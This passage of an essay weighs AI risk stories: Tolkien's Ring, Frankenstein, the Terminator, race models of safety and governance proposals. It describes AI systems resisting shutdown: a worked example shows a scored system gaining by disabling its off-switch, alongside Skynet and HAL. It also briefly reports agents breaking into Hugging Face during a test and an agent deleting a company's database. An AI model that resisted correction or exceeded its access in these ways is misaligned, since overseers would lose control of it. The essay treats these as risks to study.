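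Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the team in second place can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d. Its expected gain from winning that way is therefore about s − d. If it accepts second place, it can expect s(1 − e). It will accept as long as

s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can thus afford a safety level of d/e and no more, or full safety if d/e is above 1.

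| Lead (d) | Rival's enmity (e) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

Doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity, so Boromir's argument has some merit. But only one team can lead, and its lead shrinks when other teams follow his advice or new teams enter. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the average lead is 0.3 with two teams and 0.15 with five. At e = 1, this raises the average chance of disaster from 70 to 85 per cent.

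In the formula d/e, e describes the team in second place, and nothing in the formula reflects the leader's good intentions. A leader who would use AI generously gains no extra room for caution unless its rival believes it would, and so minds losing less.

A story that casts a rival company or country as Sauron raises enmity, e, by making that rival's victory unbearable, though Armstrong and colleagues do not draw this inference. With a lead of 0.3, a rise in e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent. The paper leaves out values of e above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but someone who took the comparison with Sauron seriously might well feel that way.

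Gandalf's refusal of the Ring is also a warning against one's own victory, and a small extension of the model shows how much heeding it could reduce the risk. Suppose the team in second place takes the warning to heart and values its own success at only 0.8. With d = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader can then raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 40 to 20 per cent. With e = 1, the chance of disaster does not fall, because a team that thinks losing is as bad as disaster will take any chance of winning. Gandalf's lesson therefore helps only among rivals who do not see each other as quite as bad as Sauron. People who remember the story's enemy but forget Gandalf's refusal make the race more dangerous.

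These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race with one winner and assumes that safety always slows development. A reader in the discussion *AI arms race* objects that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. That is surely right up to a point, since most customers would reject an agent that deletes their database. The objection is weaker for dangers that appear only after a system has become very capable, because customers would not have noticed them earlier.

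### Sharing it

OpenAI's stated policy matches the lesson Altman drew from the Ring. Its *Built for broad benefit* says the future will be safer if power is broadly distributed. In August 2026 Altman told an interviewer he feared that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

"Sharing" can mean at least three things, and a company can easily do one without the others. It can share the benefits of AI, for example through cheaper medicine. It can share access, by letting anyone use its models. Or it can share control, by letting other people decide what it trains and when it stops. Someone who pays for a chatbot has access and some of the benefits, but the company still decides what the chatbot will refuse to do and can withdraw it.

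Tolkien's world contains an unpleasant example of shared access. Nine men accepted lesser rings and became Sauron's servants, the Ringwraiths. Tolkien explains in his letter to Elgar that Sauron controlled their wills through those nine rings. Handing out rings did not weaken Sauron, because he kept the means of ruling their wearers. AI subscribers are not in that danger, but a company can also share access while keeping control, so Altman's remedy is incomplete until he says who could overrule OpenAI.

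Publishing a model's weights would share control more fully, but it brings back the problem of Pandora's jar, because if the model could help build weapons, anyone could use it for that.

A narrower kind of sharing helps in the race model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A rival that expects a fair share of the winner's gains has less reason to cut corners to avoid losing. But the rival has to believe it will get that share, and a company's promise about what it will do after winning is hard to enforce, because by then the company may be stronger than anyone trying to hold it to its word.

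### Putting it under a common authority

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies spoke in favour of some authority above their own firms. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports Altman's view that AI could go very badly if people lose control of the future to it, or if too much power ends up in one place, such as a single laboratory or country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported slowing down, provided no handful of organisations could control the mechanism and many countries, fields and universities had a voice in it.

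Such an authority could reduce both the number of teams and the hostility between them. But if it owned the most powerful AI, it would be the new holder of the Ring, and Tolkien's objection to Gandalf would apply to it. A coalition of well-meaning governments could also rule for everyone's good in a way that nobody could refuse.

One reply is that governments have always held great power and citizens have learned to restrain them. Dean Ball, who was on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but wrote in his own name, explains in his essay *These Parchment Barriers* why AI might weaken that restraint. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, officials to run the state, and workers to pay taxes. If enough of these people refused, the ruler fell. A government with autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and income from data centres would need far fewer people to cooperate. Its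 constitution might still list everyone's rights, but the people would have lost much of their power to enforce them.

OpenAI's own history provides an example of this kind of restraint. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Opinions differ on whether the staff were right, but they could overrule the board because the company could not function without them. If AI did most of their work, a similar threat would be much weaker, whichever side they took.

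Ball's argument leaves room for a common authority, but favours one that can inspect and forbid training runs over one that owns a superintelligence. An inspectorate can stop a training run without having a superintelligence of its own, just as the council in the novel can decide what should happen to the Ring without wearing it. An inspectorate can still abuse its power or favour one country's companies, but it can do much less damage than an authority that owns a superintelligence.

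### Destroying it

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern case for relinquishment in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals or small groups do enormous harm, partly because the products could copy themselves. He proposed that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that compliance would be difficult to verify.

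The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition would not cover existing AI, and it could be lifted, whereas nobody in the novel proposes storing the Ring until experts agree on how to use it safely.

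OpenAI moved some way towards this position in November 2026. In an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, it said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The essay proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The relinquishment is therefore conditional, and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the same essay calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

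Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the nearest equivalent to throwing the Ring into Mount Doom is deciding not to build it. That is easier in one way, because nobody has to give up something they already hold. But the decision can't be final, whereas destroying the Ring ends Sauron's power and he can't make another. The methods are published and known to thousands of researchers, and copies of existing models sit on computers all over the world. A country that dismantled its laboratories would still have people who knew how to rebuild them.

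A ban would therefore have to target things that are scarce and visible. The largest training runs need specialised chips and huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a file or an idea, so a ban might work for as long as superintelligence requires them. If better methods reduced the computing power needed, inspectors would have to watch many more places, and the ban would get weaker every year. Unlike destroying the Ring, giving up AI would require continuous enforcement.

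In its essay, OpenAI also promises to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that could serve as a basis for the thresholds. The race model gives a reason for caution. With two teams at e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.9, the average chance of disaster is 55 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 70 per cent if everyone knows both. Teams that know the race is close are tempted to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and a limit that nobody can measure is useless. Publishing progress is therefore likely to help if rivals accept the limits, but may do harm if they only learn how close they are.

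Frodo fails at the fire, where the temptation to keep the Ring is greatest, which suggests that a company's promise to stop short of superintelligence would also be hardest to keep near the end. By then the company would have spent the money, its rivals might be close behind, and the model would be the most valuable thing it had ever made. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. This is some evidence that companies can stop for a while, but weak evidence that one would stop for good.

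In the novel, Frodo fails to destroy the Ring, and it is destroyed only because Gollum seizes it and falls into the fire. Tolkien saw Providence in this. Policymakers cannot count on a similar rescue, so they should not leave the final decision to whoever controls a powerful AI. Instead, they should agree on the stopping point in advance and give outsiders the power to enforce it.

### Is AI enough like the Ring?

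The Ring is a poor analogy for AI in general, because AI is many products made by many companies, and most of them do mundane work such as drafting emails or sorting photographs. This objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim about a project that could dominate all the others. It also has little bearing on Altman's version, since people can wish to be the one in control while several contenders remain. Having several strong companies does reduce the danger, because each can check the others, but three companies that acted together would leave everyone else in much the same position as one would.

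AI also has large benefits, whereas the Ring offers little besides invisibility and domination. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's essay mentions gains in science, medicine, business and cyber defence. Anyone who proposes giving up AI has to account for the patients who would wait longer for a treatment. Giving up power also brings losses in Tolkien's story. The elves use their own three rings to heal and preserve, and these lose their power when the One Ring is destroyed. The elves accept the loss and leave Middle-earth. Their choice was easier to justify than a general ban on AI would be, because they faced certain conquest if Sauron recovered the Ring, whereas experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The benefits are therefore a strong reason not to give up AI as a whole. They are a weaker reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence alone, since people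 could keep using today's systems, though such a ban would still forgo whatever only a superintelligence could provide.

A third difference is that the Ring corrupts by magic. It carries part of Sauron's power and works to return to him, while a computer program has no such hold over its owner. Altman may be right that he feels no different, but power can corrupt people without magic. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or dismiss them. A person who no longer needs anybody escapes these pressures, and such a position also attracts people who want power for its own sake. Some people still resist corruption. *Addiction to power in The Lord of the Rings* cites the critic Katz, who reads the novel as a set of answers to Plato's question of whether a just person would be corrupted by almost unlimited power. Boromir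 is corrupted although he means well, while Galadriel sees what she would become and refuses the Ring.

Nobody can tell in advance which of the two a particular chief executive resembles, and asking him doesn't help much. Tolkien thought that if Frodo had kept the Ring, his own commands would have seemed good to him for a long time. An honest ruler and a corrupted one would both say they felt fine, so a critic who treats Altman's calm as a symptom of corruption makes the charge impossible to disprove. It is more useful to ask who could stop him, or anyone else in his position, and whether they still could if his company no longer needed their labour.

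## Do Frankenstein and the Terminator mislead people about AI?

Tolkien's Ring is dangerous because of what people do with it. In *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films, the creation acts for itself, which is closer to what many people imagine when they hear about losing control of AI. Writers on AI often complain that both stories mislead the public. Some of these complaints are about the stories as people remember them, which differ from what Mary Shelley wrote and James Cameron filmed.

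### What Victor Frankenstein did wrong

People often use Frankenstein's name to warn against making something at all, as when opponents of genetically modified food call it "frankenfood". In *Love Your Monsters*, the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour (2012) objects that Victor Frankenstein's crime was to abandon his creature, not to invent it. Victor flees the laboratory as soon as the creature comes to life. When they meet again in the Alps, it tells him, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

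Much of the novel supports this reading. The creature first tries, clumsily, to befriend a French family living in the woods, and it turns to murder only after people repeatedly reject it. Latour, writing about environmental politics, wanted environmentalists to treat unintended consequences as normal and stay to deal with them instead of giving up on invention. An AI developer who followed his advice would keep watching a model after releasing it, repair it when it went wrong, and withdraw it if repairs failed, though a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

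The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and ethics, replies that Latour leaves out half of Victor's failure. Victor works alone, for his own glory, and nobody checks what he is doing. He thinks of the creature as material for a great achievement, so he is unprepared to look after it when it comes to life. In her 1831 preface, Shelley called any human attempt to imitate the Creator "supremely frightful". *Frankenstein* also opens with lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks God whether he requested to be made. Adam is objecting to having been created at all, which a kinder upbringing would not address.

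The popular reading also has some basis in the plot. The creature asks for a female companion, and Victor begins to make one. Then he imagines the pair having children, "a race of devils" who would endanger the human species, and he tears her apart. The New Atlantis criticises his reasons, because he is again thinking about the fate of mankind and ignoring the creature he owes something to. Someone worried about a technology that can copy itself might call destroying the companion the one prudent thing he does. The novel therefore supports both the lesson that Victor should have cared for the first creature and the lesson that he may have been right not to make a second.

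A creator who stays with his creation may still judge it badly, because pride might make him the last person to notice a problem. *Love Your Scapegoats*, Hamilton's reply to Latour, reworks the plot of *Frankenstein* so that the creature's true maker is Victor's chemistry professor, who glories in the result while Victor, his anxious assistant, runs away.

Latour's comparison with bringing up children has a further weakness when people apply it to AI. By its own account, Shelley's creature begins with good intentions and loses them through neglect, but the coin-collecting system learned the wrong goal without being neglected. Developers may have a duty to look after their models, but they cannot assume that attention will make the models turn out well.

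The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov disliked the popular version for a different reason. In a passage that Roger Clarke quotes, Asimov recalls growing up on stories in which inventors built robots and the robots destroyed them, a "dull hundred-times-told tale". He called the fear behind such stories the "Frankenstein complex". He thought people could guard against the dangers of knowledge without retreating from it, as they do when they put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires. From 1940 he wrote about robots with built-in safety laws. The comparison with knives is reasonable up to a point, but engineers cannot yet see the danger in an AI system as clearly as anyone can see a knife's sharp edge. Many of Asimov's own plots also depend on his laws having effects that the robots' makers did not foresee.

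### What Skynet wants

People who write about AI risk often say their concern is nothing like *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast that science fiction had done some damage by showing robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris dismissed the idea of machines that become "spontaneously malicious" as a cartoon fear.

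A blogger called skluug, who claims no expertise in AI, checked the dialogue of the first two *Terminator* films and found no sign that Skynet, the military network, hates people. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Critics who blame *The Terminator* for the idea that AI would hate people have misremembered the film, although that idea is a poor guide to AI.

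Other features of the films are misleading. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning, whereas real AI systems have gained abilities over a long series of models. The speed is open to dispute, because some researchers expect a sudden jump in ability. But a system does not need to be conscious to do harm, so someone watching for signs of consciousness would be watching for the wrong thing. The robots' bodies are also misleading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were software and needed no bodies.

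The war against the machines is the least realistic part of *The Terminator*, because people have a fair chance of winning it. A real superintelligence would leave them little chance, and a much weaker system could not fight a war at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning because it would not be much fun to watch. He thought such an extinction might be far likelier than a heroic victory over robots.

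People can also go wrong by trying too hard to distance AI risk from the film. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in Vox that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. He drew on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one of which involves systems that seek influence. As skluug points out, Matthews took this to mean influence over people through persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence more broadly and that "controls the military" was a central example, which brings the scenario much closer to Skynet.

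Skynet's resistance when its operators try to switch it off is harder to dismiss. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known attempt.

### Do such stories project human ambition onto machines?

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), argues that fears of machine domination confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals and gather resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them together. Engineers need not build that desire into an intelligent machine. On this view, people who expect a superintelligence to treat humans as humans have treated animals are wrongly attributing human habits to machines.

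Pinker's objection is a good one against stories in which a machine simply wants to rule. But the researchers he is criticising agree that intelligence and goals are separate. Their worry is the one Russell added to the Midas story, that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources whatever its task, even if it has no wish to dominate.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a system is scored like Soares's broom, with 1 for a finished job and 0 otherwise. It will certainly finish if nobody interferes, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch. This is true whether the job is curing a disease or booking a holiday.

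The obvious fix, giving the system a score of 1 for being switched off as well, creates a new problem when the job is difficult. A system with only a 90 per cent chance of finishing would score better by provoking its operators into switching it off than by working. Supervision can help more. In the original example, suppose the operators have a 20 per cent chance of catching any tampering and ending the job. Tampering then scores 0.8, less than the 0.9 for leaving the switch alone. On this argument, a system has a reason to resist being switched off, but other reasons can outweigh it. How often real systems resist depends on their training and supervision, and researchers have to test them to find out.

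Pinker adds that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". That is true, but people readily cooperate with useful systems. The company that lost its database and backups in April 2026 had given its agent the access it needed to delete them. Pinker also thinks stories about misread wishes refute themselves, because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but cannot understand a simple request. But understanding a request is different from adopting it as a goal, as Yudkowsky's confidence trickster shows. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, but tests need safeguards too, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during one.

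Some of Pinker's case rests on his 2019 description of AI as limited to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning, which is now badly out of date. His argument about institutions has held up better. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from the accidents. Films about AI usually leave out the inspectors, insurers and safety engineers who would be at work long before any catastrophe. These people may well prevent many AI accidents by learning from earlier ones. They would be less help with an accident so large or so fast that nobody could learn from it afterwards, which was also Wiener's concern.

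### Evidence from things that never happened

A film is not evidence of how real AI will behave, even if it gets an AI's motives right. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes how easily people forget this. Someone says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", and someone else objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The second speaker knows the film is fiction but treats it as a historical precedent, as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth.

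Yudkowsky admits to doing something similar. In a discussion of brain implants, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced implants but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character did not exist, so what happened to him was not evidence about implants.

The problem affects careful science fiction as well as silly films. A forecaster can give one possibility a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, and admit to not knowing about the rest, but a novelist has to choose one and describe it. Readers who ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped most of the work, which is to identify the futures that deserve attention among a vast number of possible ones.

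One psychological effect that could make this worse is availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Yudkowsky suspects that a two-hour film does a lot of damage in this way, but he cites no experiment with films. He relies partly on research into priming, in which a glimpse of a word is supposed to shift people's judgements. Other psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. Availability is a reasonable explanation for why Skynet comes up so often, but we need separate evidence to know how far films change what the public believes about AI.

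Added detail can also make a scenario seem more probable, although it can only make it less so. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be likelier than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. But the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. (Both are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.) Students made the same mistake about a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand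 people. They gave it a 2.2 per cent chance, but gave 3.1 per cent to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

One objection is that nobody in these experiments contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Perhaps the first group of forecasters gave too low an estimate because they had not thought of Poland. In that case the scenario helped the second group, and Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination.

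People still make the mistake when they see both versions side by side. The authors asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer must be wrong, but 58 per cent chose it. In another group, where the man over 55 was unrelated to the man who had the heart attack, only 29 per cent made the mistake. The causal link between age and heart attacks apparently made the combination seem more likely. Stories are full of such links, because events in a good plot have causes.

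### One route and many

A simplified version of Skynet's rise has five steps. An army puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons, the computer becomes able to make its own plans, it comes to treat people as a threat, its operators fail to switch it off, and its attack succeeds. Suppose each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent. A viewer who accepts the steps one at a time may still feel that the whole story is likely, because each step looks more likely than not.

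The arithmetic so far supports the sceptic, but arithmetic can also support the case for worry. Suppose AI could cause a disaster by any of ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 per cent, even though each route is unlikely on its own.

Another reason Tversky and Kahneman give for not using scenarios to estimate probabilities is that scenarios make a plan's success through a series of likely steps seem more probable than a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. A film shows one route in detail and leaves out the others, so it can lead someone to overestimate the danger from Skynet and underestimate the danger from AI as a whole. Refuting the film doesn't correct the second error. If Skynet is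 one of the ten routes and a critic proves it impossible, the total risk falls only from 40 to 37 per cent.

People can abuse both calculations. A sceptic can make any disaster look remote by dividing it into more and more steps, especially if some are unnecessary or become much more likely once earlier ones have happened. An alarmist can make disaster look almost certain by listing more routes, when many of them have a common cause. Suppose all ten routes require a type of AI that has only a 20 per cent chance of ever existing, and each has a 25 per cent chance if that AI exists. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 19 per cent, rather than the 40 per cent it would be if the routes were independent. These figures are all invented, but they show why an estimate of the danger has to include both the steps within each route and the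 connections between routes, which a single story doesn't provide.

### Complaints about the Terminator's picture

Two groups that often disagree about AI object to pictures of the Terminator. People who warn of future catastrophe say the pictures make them look ridiculous. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on all sides of the debate were annoyed with journalists who used such pictures.

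Comparing people's concerns about AI to *The Terminator* is a convenient way to dismiss them. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". But Green might have found the second group's concerns far-fetched even if the film had never existed. The complaints come from people whose reputations are at stake, and they don't establish how much harm the pictures did.

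The blogger skluug thinks denying the resemblance does more harm. The basic worry is that people may build AI that is more powerful than they are and may not share their goals, which is also the premise of *The Terminator*. A speaker who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines wiping out humanity will sound confused or evasive. This is sensible advice, but a speaker who simply says "yes, like Skynet" also suggests a sudden awakening, metal skeletons and a winnable war, and then has to spend time correcting those impressions.

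The other group says that the film draws attention away from AI already in use. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, begins with a remark by Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on bias in AI, that pop culture has "this huge power to shape" how people think. Reynolds, rather than Gebru, argues that this power diverts attention, with support from the AI ethicist Giada Pistilli, who wrote that a focus on science-fiction problems feeds panic while people neglect the technology's actual risks.

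Reynolds is mainly concerned with war. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the country would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that could make decisions faster, even bad ones. Reynolds thinks such talk encourages people to seek safety in faster weapons development and distracts them from the duller software that armed forces already use to process data, analyse intelligence and choose targets. He notes that the company Palantir had said its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine, and that such projects change how the US military fights without anyone building a superintelligent robot.

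His quotations show that officials used the film to talk about AI, but not that they or anyone else would have paid more attention to targeting software if they had never seen it. The film can also draw attention to present-day weapons. Jacobin's *The Terminator's Vision of AI Warfare Is Now Reality* (2024) used the film's fortieth anniversary to write about AI-powered drones and autonomous weapons in Gaza and Ukraine. Still, a film about machines that shoot people is more likely to make people think of drones than of a program that recommends targets to an officer, which is what Reynolds most wants them to notice.

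## Can the warning do more harm than the danger?

Some critics say that frightening stories about AI both mislead people and lead them to act in ways that do more harm than the dangers the stories describe. They argue that fear blocks progress or invites tyranny, benefits the companies it seems to accuse, and draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Others worry that false alarms reduce public trust, though several of the critics who make these arguments also tell frightening stories themselves.

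### The regulator as villain

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the firm's website, he traces the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, by way of *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. He accepts that such myths have a purpose, since fire can burn down cities, but he complains that they leave out the benefits of technology and stir up emotion when people need to reason.

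PRINT Magazine's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale* disputes this reading. Andreessen could have called Prometheus a hero and compared the regulators to Zeus, who punished Prometheus for helping people.

He does cast them as villains. The essay warns of a world government that monitors every computer, and of "thought police" who decide what AI may say. It names a Chinese victory in the AI race as the greatest risk. A few months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) called AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and invited readers to conquer dragons. He listed the precautionary principle among his enemies, which he said were bad ideas, not bad people. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

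Without the dragons, this is a serious argument about the harm of delay. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a pause would put off that benefit by one year. If the pause also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people, it would save more lives on average than it lost as long as the reduction was more than 1 in 8,000. Calling delay murder does not settle whether a pause would reduce the risk that much. Andreessen thinks there is no such risk, because AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone, but Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without wanting anything. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what evidence would prove the worriers wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near.

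Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 about the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before its end. According to recordings quoted by SpaceDaily, he said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fortune (2026) reports that he also calls such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In his theory, they serve the Antichrist without knowing it, because a tyrant could take over the treaties and global institutions they ask for.

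In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe looked for this figure in literature. They discuss Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), which describes an island whose scientists have mastered nature and decide which of their discoveries to publish. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that the man who really runs the island is the Antichrist. Part of their evidence is the island's name, Bensalem, which they translate as "son of peace" or "son of safety". In their reading of St Paul, the cry "Peace and safety!" announces the Antichrist's arrival.

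This villain is hard to reconcile with the one in the lectures. Bensalem has submarines, aircraft and better weapons than Europe, and Thiel and Wolfe suspect it of planning to use them to conquer the world. A ruler who stopped all science could not do that. The two villains match only if the tyrant keeps advanced technology for himself and forbids it to everyone else. That fear is reasonable, and it is much like Tolkien's fear about Gandalf.

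A second essay by Thiel and Wolfe draws on the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a humanitarian who promises peace. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. The resemblance is suspicious but does not prove Thiel wrong. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if the people who propose AI rules are the Antichrist's foot soldiers, nobody can discuss those rules with them in good faith. The theory also treats concern for safety as a bad sign, so it gives no way to tell a harmless official from a future tyrant.

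In Solovyov's story, an elder tests the Antichrist by asking what he personally believes about Christ, and the Antichrist cannot answer. The practical equivalent is to ask who can overrule a regulator and when its powers expire.

Thiel's prediction, like Skynet's rise, depends on several steps. Fear has to lead to treaties, the treaties have to create a world authority, and a tyrant has to capture that authority and keep it. An inspectorate that can stop a training run is far from that outcome. Without the Antichrist, Thiel's argument is that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. That is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers, though it only weakly supports having no regulator.

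### Who profits from fear?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, distrusts the warnings for a different reason. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes at length from his 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and argues that their predictions help bring it about. Investors put in money because the technology seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms, and people stop asking whether anyone should build it.

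Lee Vinsel, an American scholar of technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. For example, someone who warns that a chatbot will soon control how whole nations vote is repeating the seller's exaggeration of what the chatbot can do.

Both criticisms fit some warnings better than others. O'Sullivan mainly attacks the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, but a person can think it dangerous without thinking it inevitable. The Future of Life Institute, for example, calls for a prohibition, which would be pointless if nothing could stop superintelligence. O'Sullivan's argument works better against an executive who says that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be his company. Vinsel's criticism depends on the claims being inflated, which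 people have to check case by case. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in decades-old software, Platformer took it as a sign that AI executives had been honest about new risks.

Andreessen also thinks that fear serves business interests, but he expects the opposite result. He compares AI regulation to the American prohibition of alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He argues that established companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors, whereas O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence helps them avoid it. Either could be right about a particular law, but they can hardly both be right about the main effect of fear of AI.

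OpenAI's lobbying fits O'Sullivan's account better. Platformer reports that the company opposed a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI, lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. But the California bill was a response to warnings about catastrophe, so even if the warnings helped OpenAI raise money, they also led to legislation that it opposed.

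It is also unclear whether the warnings attracted investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success drew in investors, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry.

Warnings are harder to explain as marketing when the speaker gives something up to make them. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the dangers, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

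A company's sacrifices are more ambiguous evidence of its sincerity. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to firms such as Microsoft and Apple so that they could repair the flaws it found. Wright (2026) points out in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that releasing such a model could have earned a great deal of money and upstaged a rival. But he also quotes Brad Gerstner, an investor with large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that holding it back was in the company's best long-term interest. Gerstner took the episode as proof that AI needs little regulation. If he was right about the company's interest, the decision is weak evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is open to the same doubt, because OpenAI itself estimated the pause's "real competitive cost".

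The philosopher Huw Price would give motives less attention. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) treats attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm as irrelevant unless they affect the credibility of the advice. An executive's financial interest does affect his credibility, so his warnings need support from people who don't share that interest, and Stuart Russell and many other academics provide some.

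### Do warnings of doom hide present harms?

O'Sullivan says that while people debate whether AI will wipe out humanity, they are not discussing the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm tracks. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar complaint. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested on members of the public whether one worry pushes out another.

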